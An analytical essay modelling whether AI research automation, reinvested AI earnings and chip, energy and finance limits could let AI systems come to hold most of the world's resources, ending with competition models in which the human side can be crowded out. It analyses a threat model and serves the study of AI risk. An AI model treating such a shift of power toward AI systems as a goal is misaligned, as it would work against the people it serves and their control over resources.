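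Suppose training a model involves two processes, each taking half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI doubles the efficiency of that process, total computing falls from 100 units to 75, raising overall efficiency by 33%. The next doubling reduces the total to 62.5 units, a gain of 20%, and the two after that yield gains of 11% and 6%. The other process still takes 50 units, so AI can at most double overall efficiency unless it learns to improve that process too.

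Spurts also end when a process nears a natural ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Many tasks at which agents now excel, such as speeding up an existing program, have such ceilings. The ceiling for designing better architectures is much further away, but testing them at full scale is expensive and slow.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold for only as long as a spurt lasts, so real acceleration measured during a spurt is not good evidence that it will continue. A new spurt can begin when AI becomes able to improve the process that had been holding it back, so an acceleration could consist of several spurts with pauses between them. Even one spurt could affect the balance of power if it made AI better than people at some important kind of work.

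### Fast progress in narrow skills

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that feed the loop, from broad capabilities, the skills that economic output depends on. The growth rate of broad capabilities equals the growth rate of efficiency times the percentage that broad capabilities gain from each 1% increase in efficiency. If efficiency grows twice as fast but each 1% increase adds only half as much to broad capabilities, they keep improving at the same rate.

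Automating AI research could easily fail to bring similar gains in other fields, because the conditions that make AI research suitable for automation are often missing there. An agent can test a faster training program within minutes and repeat the test thousands of times. Decisions about how to run a hospital or a ministry take years to show results, and people then disagree about whether those results were good. More efficient training would do little to supply the experience an agent needs to make such decisions well.

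A narrow acceleration is therefore weaker evidence for AI dominance than the speed of AI research suggests. In the share equation, gA is the growth of effective resources, and better benchmark scores raise it only if they let AI systems acquire or control resources.

Some narrow skills can give an AI system power directly. An attempt to break into a computer network either works or fails, so AI can practise it as it practises mathematics, and a system that could break into most networks would have power without being good at management. Selling software is another route, since the revenue can pay for skills that are harder to train. The line between narrow and broad skills may also shift, as some tasks that seemed to require broad judgement have turned out to be checkable once somebody built a good enough simulation.

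### Naam's case and METR's finding

The technology writer Ramez Naam brings together the sceptical arguments in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

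Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. According to OpenAI's data, AI can automate only short stretches of research. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last. Faster progress would also require exponentially more computing and money. Naam saw no sign in September 2026 that progress was accelerating.

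METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is most relevant to the last of these. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, accept that progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last.

Naam's estimate and METR's are hard to reconcile. Naam's estimate that the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger implies a product, G, of 0.1 to 0.2. With the multiplier 1/(1 − G), feedback that strong would eventually make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which would require a G of at least 0.4.

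Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic was in a spurt, with agents quickly finding the easy improvements that had accumulated over years of human work. The pace would fall back once those ran out. Naam also used public data, while METR saw internal data that outsiders can't examine.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the idea that easy improvements will soon run out. According to Noahpinion, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 had reportedly solved a Millennium Prize problem by 2026. Both fields reward persistence and contain many overlooked results. Mathematics also shows how quickly agents' abilities can grow. Earlier in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said that AI had helped solve about fifty problems in a well-known collection and left about six hundred untouched. He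 thought the next big advance in models might solve a few more. But proofs don't require chips for experiments, so the comparison provides little evidence about the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

METR tentatively found no convincing sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic within twelve months. This is better evidence about the near future than any of the models above, because METR's staff could see how much computing the company used and ask researchers what was slowing them down. The finding is consistent with Naam's argument that staff and computing must keep growing exponentially for progress to continue at the same pace, since both were growing at Anthropic throughout the period METR studied.

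## Reinvestment: AI earnings that pay for more AI

If AI progress needs ever more chips and staff, AI's own earnings can help pay for them. Better models bring in revenue, the revenue buys hardware and training data, and these produce better models. This loop only requires AI to do work that customers will pay for, even if it isn't good at research.

### The loop inside one company

Suppose a company owns $10 billion worth of chips, which bring in $10 billion a year. The chips lose a quarter of their value each year, so the company must spend $2.5 billion to replace what wears out or becomes obsolete. If it spends $6 billion on new chips, leaving the rest for staff, power and profits, the total value of its chips grows by $3.5 billion, or 35%. If revenue grows at the same rate, the company can increase that value by 35% again the next year.

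This is compounding without increasing returns. Returns would increase if a larger stock of chips earned more per chip, for instance by training a better model that sells at a higher price. Returns would decrease if rivals matched the model and prices fell.

Earnings also limit how fast the loop can run. To triple its stock in a year, the company would have to spend $22.5 billion, more than twice its revenue. Only outside investors could cover the difference.

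Cunningham and colleagues point out that one company can buy many more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry can't. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the price of computing historically fell by about 30% a year, but rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026. A company that triples its budget gets 4.3 times as much computing if the price falls by 30%, but only 2.3 times as much if it rises by 30%, because the extra money goes to the owners of existing chips.

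### An economy in which capital replaces labour

Economists often describe an economy's output Y with the formula

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3),

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling the capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, because each worker has more equipment but there are no more workers to use it. An economy that grows only by saving therefore slows down and eventually stops, when all its saving goes to replacing worn-out capital.

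Now suppose that AI systems and robots can do everything workers do. Capital then consists of ordinary equipment and machines that do the work of people. Doubling both doubles K and L in the formula, so output doubles too. Output is then proportional to total capital, and the diminishing returns disappear, since they came from the fixed number of workers.

An economy grows at a rate of sB − δ, however large it becomes, if each unit of capital yields B units of output a year, the economy saves a fraction s of its output, and capital wears out at a rate δ. The table compares two economies with no technical progress. Both start with capital worth three years of output, save 30% of their output and lose 5% of their capital each year.

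| Years | Output with a fixed workforce | Output when capital can replace labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 148 |

The right-hand economy grows at a steady 5%, which isn't explosive. If it produced twice as much output per unit of capital, it would grow at 15%.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature, concludes that full automation of production would by itself raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share of income. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not be enough to cause it. An economy could therefore transform even if the sceptics are right about the research loop. However, a single essential task that still needs people would bring back the bottleneck.

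### Saving rates and the ownership of wealth

When returns to capital don't fall, differences in saving matter far more. If two owners have equal wealth and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests 90% of the income and the other 50%, their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year. The ratio of their wealth grows by a factor of 1.09/1.05 each year and doubles about every 18.5 years, even though neither owner is cleverer or has increasing returns. If the owner who reinvests more had started with 1% of their combined wealth, that share would reach half after about 123 years.

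The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a general version of this problem in their 1992 paper *Evolution and Market Behavior*. Investors in their model save part of their wealth and divide those savings among assets that pay off in different circumstances. The investor whose wealth has the highest average growth, measured in logarithms, eventually owns almost everything. Growth depends on both how much the investor saves and how good their bets are, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

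Suppose that each year one of two industries booms, with equal odds, and money invested in the other is lost. One investor splits her money evenly, and another always puts 80% into the same industry. If both save the same share of their wealth, the cautious investor's wealth grows relative to the reckless one's by an average factor of 1.25 a year. But if the reckless investor saves more than 1.25 times as large a share, he eventually owns almost the whole market. In the same way, a company that puts all it has into computing could outgrow people who have better judgement but spend more of what they earn.

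The result fails if the thrifty owner's return is below about 5.6%, because reinvesting 90% of it then gives slower growth than the other owner's 5%. The result also weakens if returns fall for everyone as capital accumulates. If both owners earn 2%, the ratio takes about 88 years to double. The thrifty owner also has to keep reinvesting, but a company usually grows in order to pay its shareholders one day, and they spend some of that money.

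Taxes and gifts can also stop the process. A yearly tax of 3.7% on the thrifty owner's wealth would hold the ratio constant, while the same tax on both owners would leave it growing as before.

Saving from wages can also help an owner who reinvests less keep up with one who reinvests more. Suppose each has $100,000 and the one who reinvests less also saves $4,000 a year from a job. Both fortunes then grow by 9% in the first year. To keep up after that, the savings from wages would have to grow by 9% a year too. If automation reduced labour's share of income, as Trammell and Korinek expect, wages would do less to limit the gap, and people without capital would have little left to save.

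### Weak loops that are strong together

Growth speeds up only if returns increase somewhere; compounding and saving are not enough. Several feedback loops can together produce increasing returns even if each is too weak to do so alone.

Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software makes it improve 1.5 times as fast (an elasticity of 0.6), and that the same is true of chips. Each would have to improve twice as fast to keep up the same percentage growth, so alone, each one's percentage growth slows. Now suppose that each also helps the other, with an elasticity of 0.5. When both double in quality, each improves 2.1 times as fast (2 to the power 1.1), and percentage growth accelerates. This happens only if the help runs in both directions. If better software improved chip design but better chips did nothing for software, software's percentage growth would slow, and eventually so would that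 of chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, prove a general condition for any number of research sectors. Automation strengthens two kinds of feedback: discoveries in one sector help research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns to ideas. (In mathematical terms, the largest eigenvalue of a table of elasticities has to exceed one. In the example with two technologies it is 1.1.)

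A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes that AI does all software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors. Its output goes to infinity within six years. Real output can't do that, and the delays that Ord analysed would make the last stage of growth take longer. The more useful finding is that the other sectors need so little automation to produce this result. Bottlenecks don't change it as long as tasks are automated quickly enough.

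*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about this model, states the condition more simply: a dollar spent on running AI models must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. The return covers everything the dollar leads to, including later discoveries and the investment they pay for. A company that makes an ordinary profit on each dollar may only compound its earnings, without explosive growth.

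Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI and get a sum of three parts, which must exceed one:

- the research loop, in which AI improves algorithms. This is the product G from the discussion of self-improvement.
- the training loop, in which earnings buy data and computing for training. Its strength is the percentage by which revenue rises with a 1% gain in capability, times the response of capability to training computing and data.
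- the laboratory loop, in which earnings buy chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. Its strength is the same revenue response, times the response of capability to efficiency, times the return to research, times the weight of computing in research effort.

The formula assumes that hardware and data accumulate in proportion to output, and that computing is no longer an outside input because AI earnings pay for it.

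Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring the whole sum to future work, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Capability here means efficiency times training computing, so 1% more of either gives 1% more capability. If efficiency triples each year and training computing grows 4.5-fold, capability grows 13.5-fold. Revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. If better models caused all of that growth, 1% more capability raised revenue by 0.42%. The table uses Cunningham and colleagues' value of 0.56 for the research loop, a return to research of 1 and a weight of two thirds for computing, and it ignores data.

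| Revenue response to 1% more capability | Research loop | Training loop | Laboratory loop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.26 |
| 0.26% | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.21% | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

So a research loop well below the threshold could become part of a self-sustaining acceleration once earnings are included, but only if better models account for more than about three fifths of revenue growth. Growth might also come from sales staff, from customers who are only now discovering what older models can do, or from price changes, and nobody has separated these causes.

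The sum also doesn't measure speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, because turning money into working hardware takes time.

### Chips that design chips and robots that build robots

In the simplest form of reinvestment, companies buy chips that people already know how to make. AI could also improve the chips, and robots could build more chip factories.

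Forethought estimates that each doubling of research on computing hardware has historically doubled the computing a dollar buys about five times. That rate would be far above the threshold for acceleration if AI did the research, although the estimate would be lower if it counted only thinking and not laboratory equipment. Forethought expects chip design to be harder to automate than software. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI, and new designs need physical testing. Factories then take months to introduce a finished design and many more to produce a useful number of chips.

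Chip production is the slowest loop because a new factory takes years to build. To close this loop, robots would have to mine and transport the materials, build the factories and run them. Returns would then be constant almost by definition, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also improved their own design, returns would be increasing.

Forethought gives rough odds that each loop would accelerate on its own once AI fully automated it: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds are 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The 80% also relies on innovation continuing to make up for scarce natural resources, as it has in the past.

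The loops with the best odds have the longest delays, and delay limits growth even when returns are high. Suppose each unit of robots and factories can build p new units a year, but a new unit needs L years before it starts work. The units that start today date from a time when the stock was smaller, so the growth rate g satisfies

g = p·e^(−gL).

The table shows how long the stock takes to double, ignoring wear.

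| Delay before new units work | Each unit builds half a unit a year | Each unit builds one unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 years | 10 months |
| 18 months | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

Robots that are twice as productive cut the doubling time by 45% if the delay is three months, but by only 31% if it is three years. Halving the three-year delay helps about as much as making the robots 60% more productive. Forethought describes a scenario where the software and chip design loops are too weak to cause an explosion by themselves. An explosion driven by all three loops then starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020 to 2024 and becomes very fast only later, partly because AI finds quicker ways to build factories.

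### Earnings and outside money in 2026

The best public figures on the company loop come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, about 13 times its revenue in the same period of 2025.

Anthropic's growth was uneven. Revenue in the second quarter was about two and a half times that of the first, a pace that would multiply it more than thirtyfold in a year. Third-quarter revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that pace, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year. In early 2026, Todd warned against extrapolating from Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year partly by taking market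 share from OpenAI. The combined revenue of the leading companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

The next table shows how much of their costs Anthropic and OpenAI covered from revenue. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its 2025 figures come from a leaked audited statement described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The 2026 costs are calculated from Anthropic's reported operating losses.

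| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

In 2025, both companies depended on outside money for most of their spending. By 2026, Anthropic funded nearly all of its spending itself. Its net loss of $104 billion for the nine months was mainly an accounting charge. The company had borrowed through notes that investors can exchange for shares, and it recorded the charge because the notes rose in value as the company did.

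Anthropic looks better still on other measures. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the same months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts the half-year's cash flow at positive $3.9 billion and quotes the prospectus as stating that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion of it in June. Anthropic had therefore used less than $10 billion of investors' money, net.

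Revenue has also grown faster than the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. In the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, it spent about $5 billion, which was about 29% of revenue.

But the company plans to operate at a far larger scale. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments to buy and lease at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months of September. (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives slightly higher figures.) If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over a year, less than the payments due. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, the payments would take 36% of the year's revenue.

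Investors are supplying additional money. The share sale and a private sale to other technology companies raised $107.3 billion, of which about $105 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to its founders. The $105 billion is more than three times the company's revenue for the nine months, and at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the existing owners gave up only about 7% of the company to raise it. Together with the $131.8 billion already in hand, Anthropic has about $237 billion, or about a quarter of the commitments.

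Outside money can let the loop run faster than earnings alone would allow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a company's whole budget as dependent on capability, because a better model attracts investors as well as customers. That version of the loop depends on what investors believe. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes investors cutting their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. If the expected earnings don't arrive, outside funding stops, whereas a company that funds itself from earnings can continue when investors lose interest.

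Anthropic's near balance also leaves out some outside money, because it rents much of its computing from cloud companies that buy the chips. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, its contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Much of the capital at risk is therefore on other companies' books. Those companies are also raising money. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

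Some of this money returns to the companies that invested it. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing and compete with it. When a supplier invests a billion dollars in an AI company that spends it on renting the supplier's computers, the supplier's sales rise without any new customer. To measure how far AI earnings pay for more AI across the industry, we would need to compare the money coming from customers outside the industry with all hardware purchases, which we can't do from Anthropic's accounts.

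The growth of the chip stock indirectly indicates how much of the spending on new chips AI revenue could pay for. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, as it used to, spending on new chips would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to sustain that growth. Revenue has grown faster than this, so the share of spending it could pay for should be rising. If prices rose by 30% a year instead, spending would have to grow 4.3-fold a year, and revenue would barely keep pace.

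### Small effects in the rest of the economy

The economy-wide loop needs AI to raise total output, and there is little sign of that so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three.

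These forecasts imply an extremely weak loop. If capability grows 13.5-fold a year for three years and output rises by 0.8% over that period, each doubling of capability adds less than 0.1% to output. The training and laboratory loops together then add about 0.002 to the sum of loops, which stays at 0.56.

The survey could easily be out of date, because its three years include a long period before companies had AI agents that could complete hours of work. Managers also may not notice gains that employees keep to themselves. According to Hindustan Times, the number of organisations that pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose within a year from under 1,000 to almost 12,000. Presumably most of them think they benefit from it. But 12,000 is a tiny fraction of the world's firms, so they could be right even if the survey's average is accurate.

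Output statistics also miss benefits that users don't pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. This is a reason to think AI matters more than the survey suggests, but it doesn't strengthen the reinvestment loop, because companies can't buy chips with benefits that go to their customers. In the share equation, these benefits count on the human side.

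For now, AI companies can grow quickly in an economy that hardly changes, because they are small and can take over spending that used to go elsewhere. They can't do this for long at present growth rates. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year. If it tripled every year, it would reach $5.5 trillion in four years, roughly a twentieth of current annual world output. Before then, either AI will visibly affect its customers' output or AI revenue will grow much more slowly.

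## Energy, chips and capital as ceilings on growth

Money makes the AI side grow only if somebody can turn it into working computers, which need factories, land and electricity. Shortages of chips and power already slow construction, and such limits could eventually stop the feedback that drives AI's growth. That would not necessarily stop the shift of power, because AI systems could hold most of the world's resources by then.

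### Electricity and grid connections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its newer World Energy Outlook puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

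The world could generate that much. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity over the next ten years, up from 5,000 GW in the previous ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Data centres have a capacity of about 120 GW, and the IEA's central scenario adds another 120 GW by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Even if the new power plants ran at a quarter of their capacity on average, about five months of additions could supply the new data centres.

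Connecting data centres to the grid is harder. More than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for connections. The IEA calculates that yearly grid spending has to rise by about half from $400 billion. The extra $200 billion is only about a quarter of what five large technology companies will invest this year, so the main obstacle is probably the time needed for permits and construction. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grid can supply at its peak, and the IEA doubts that developers will build them all. Some developers plan to generate their own power. By August 2026, they and their suppliers had planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centres in the United States, nearly as much as the European Union's total gas capacity.

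The IEA's forecast for electricity use implies that AI computing will soon grow much more slowly. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. If chips also did 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, total computing would grow 1.7-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold recently. But the forecast may be too low. The capacity of the 93 large AI data centres the IEA tracks grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW, and the agency expects it to reach about 50 GW when they are complete.

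### Chips and construction time

The IEA also reports shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. It expects these shortages to last for years and has moderated its forecast because of them.

More money could relieve the chip shortage, but slowly, because chip factories take years to build. The factories' customers can afford to fund more of them. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, calculates that Nvidia, which designs chips, earned enough in 2025 alone to pay for three years of investment by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them.

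Data centres also take longer to build as they get bigger. In *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical. Sites above one gigawatt usually take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion will take four or five. Longer build times slow the reinvestment loop and mean that companies must commit money to a larger data centre before they know whether the models from the last one will pay for it.

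### Running out of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. He projects that the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032, and that total investment will average 3.63% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of GDP than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. His figure for the United States alone exceeds the IEA's for the whole world, although his covers two more years, so forecasters disagree widely about how much developers will build.

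According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), the Terafab project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI aims to produce more than a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, installing one terawatt would cost $41 trillion, more than the annual GDP of the United States. Running it continuously would take about 31% as much electricity as the world used in 2025.

Even current spending strains large technology companies' finances. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows that five of these companies together already invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their investment to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly rely on loans, leases and outside investors. The bank UBS finds that demand for their bonds has weakened and that growth in their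 spending could peak in 2027, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*.

Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics told CBS News, in *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, that justifying such spending would take about $2 trillion of AI revenue by the early 2030s, which he thinks very unlikely. His view implies that revenue growth will slow sharply, because Anthropic's revenue alone would pass $2 trillion in five years if it only doubled every year. If revenue falls short, companies may cut investment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns could limit progress.

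A more general version of this argument is that GDP will limit AI spending before it buys enough progress. Cunningham and colleagues credit this version to a forthcoming paper by their co-author, the economist Basil Halperin. Suppose AI investment is 2.5% of output and doubles every year while output grows by 3%. Investment would reach 10% of output in about two years and 100% in less than six. Long before then, its growth would have to slow to 3% a year, the same as output. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, companies' purchases of computing would then grow 1.5-fold a year, down from 2.9-fold.

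How serious this is depends on how much AI raises output. Let g be the growth rate of capability, and let e be the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%. Output also grows at a rate n for other reasons, and the computing a dollar buys grows at a rate p. If AI investment is a fixed share of output, computing grows at n + p + e·g. Suppose that 1% more computing raises capability by 1% through training and by r% through research, where r is the return to research. Then

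g = (1 + r)(n + p + e·g), so g = (1 + r)(n + p)/(1 − (1 + r)e).

The table sets r at 1, n at 3% and the yearly fall in computing prices at 30%.

| Output response to 1% more capability (e) | Yearly growth in capability | Yearly growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2.2-fold | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2.6-fold | 13% |
| 0.25% | 4.7-fold | 52% |

The first row is close to what the executives' survey implied. On the figures used earlier, capability has been growing 13.5-fold a year, so running out of GDP would slow it dramatically. The limit loosens only if AI has an effect on the economy that nobody could miss, and at a response of 0.5% it disappears. (The formula leaves out AI's own work on research, which would raise every figure for capability.)

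*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing would affect AI agents. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes 50% of the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the current trend.

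The forecasting model was tested by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, time horizons rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. But the forecast assumes that research progress depends only on compute for experiments, which rules out a software feedback loop. METR later found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against that assumption.

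*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion from funding alone. It argues that investment can't keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050.

### Local opposition

Voters can also limit construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is about a tenth of what the five technology companies plan to invest in 2026 alone.

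Opposition to data centres has since gained political strength. CBS News reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' wins in the 2026 midterm elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. They don't expect construction to stop, because projects with permits can continue and opponents' proposals range from moderate rules to moratoriums. Developers can also move to places that want them. Forethought names China and Saudi Arabia as countries willing and able to expand their industry quickly. Local opposition therefore mostly delays growth, but an international agreement to restrict construction could cap it.

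### Limits that delay and limits that cap

A delay makes little difference in the share equation. In the first section's fast example, AI took about 20 years to go from a 1% share to half. If its growth stopped for three years and then resumed, it would take about 23. But a cap changes the share AI ultimately reaches.

Shortages of grid connections, electrical transformers, memory and chip packaging delay growth rather than cap it, since people know how to make more of all of them. A shortage of finance could do either. Investors who lose confidence can return, but if AI can receive only a fixed share of economic output, that share caps spending for as long as AI does little to raise output.

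The physical limits on growth are very far above current levels. Forethought estimates how much each part of AI development could still increase effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by software efficiency.

| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 |
| Better chips | 10^6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 10^5 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | a further 10^9 |

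The figure for chips comes mostly from approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit. Current chip technology allows only a hundredfold improvement. The software figure is the most speculative. Forethought assumes that the first AI system to match top human experts will learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, and that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the human brain. Nobody has demonstrated anything close to that. But even if the true software figure were a billion times smaller, the first three rows would still multiply to 10^14.

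Data centres used about 55 GW on average in 2025. The limit in the third row is 100,000 times as much, or 5,500 terawatts. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity would need roughly as much area as all the land on Earth to supply that, so AI would come into conflict with people over land long before it reached this limit.

### How low a ceiling has to be

Biologists often describe growth towards a ceiling with the logistic equation

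dA/dt = g·A·(1 − A/K),

where A is the size of the AI side, g is its growth rate when it is small, and K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, growth is nearly exponential. It slows as A approaches K, then stops.

Suppose AI starts with 1% of effective resources and grows by 30% a year at first, while human resources stay constant.

| Ceiling K, compared with human resources | Final AI share | Years until AI holds half |
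|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 9% | never |
| equal | 50% | approaches half without passing it |
| 2 times | 67% | 20 |
| 10 times | 91% | 18 |
| 100 times | 99% | 18 |

Without a ceiling, AI would also take about 18 years to reach half. A ceiling protects people only if it is low relative to what they hold.

Electricity might not be a tight ceiling on AI's growth. If AI ever used energy as efficiently as a human brain, a small share of the world's electricity could support about as much thinking as people do. Today's AI is far less efficient than that. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so all human brains together use about 165 GW. The IEA forecasts that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. That averages 108 GW, about two thirds of what human brains use.

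If AI's resources stopped growing at a fixed ceiling, human resources could also catch up by continuing to grow. If AI stopped at 100 times the resources humans had at that point, and human resources grew by 3% a year, catching up would take about 156 years. This could happen only if human growth didn't need the same energy and land that stopped AI.

### Competition for the same resources

Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations for two populations that compete. Applied to AI and humans, they are

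dA/dt = gA·A·(1 − (A + αH)/KA)

dH/dt = gH·H·(1 − (H + βA)/KH).

KA and KH are the sizes AI and humans would each reach alone. The coefficient α measures how much room one unit on the human side takes from AI, and β measures the reverse. Both coefficients are 0 if the two sides need completely different resources, and 1 if they need the same resources in the same amounts.

Suppose the available resources could support 120 units of AI alone or 100 units of humans alone.

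| Overlap in needs (α = β) | AI in the long run | Humans in the long run | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 53 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 111 | 11 | 91% |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 100% |

With no overlap, a 20% advantage gives AI a small majority, but with complete overlap the same advantage eliminates the other side. The growth rates gA and gH affect how long this takes but not the result. Unlike in the share equation, where the faster-growing side wins, the winner here is the side that can keep growing under greater scarcity, even if it grows slowly.

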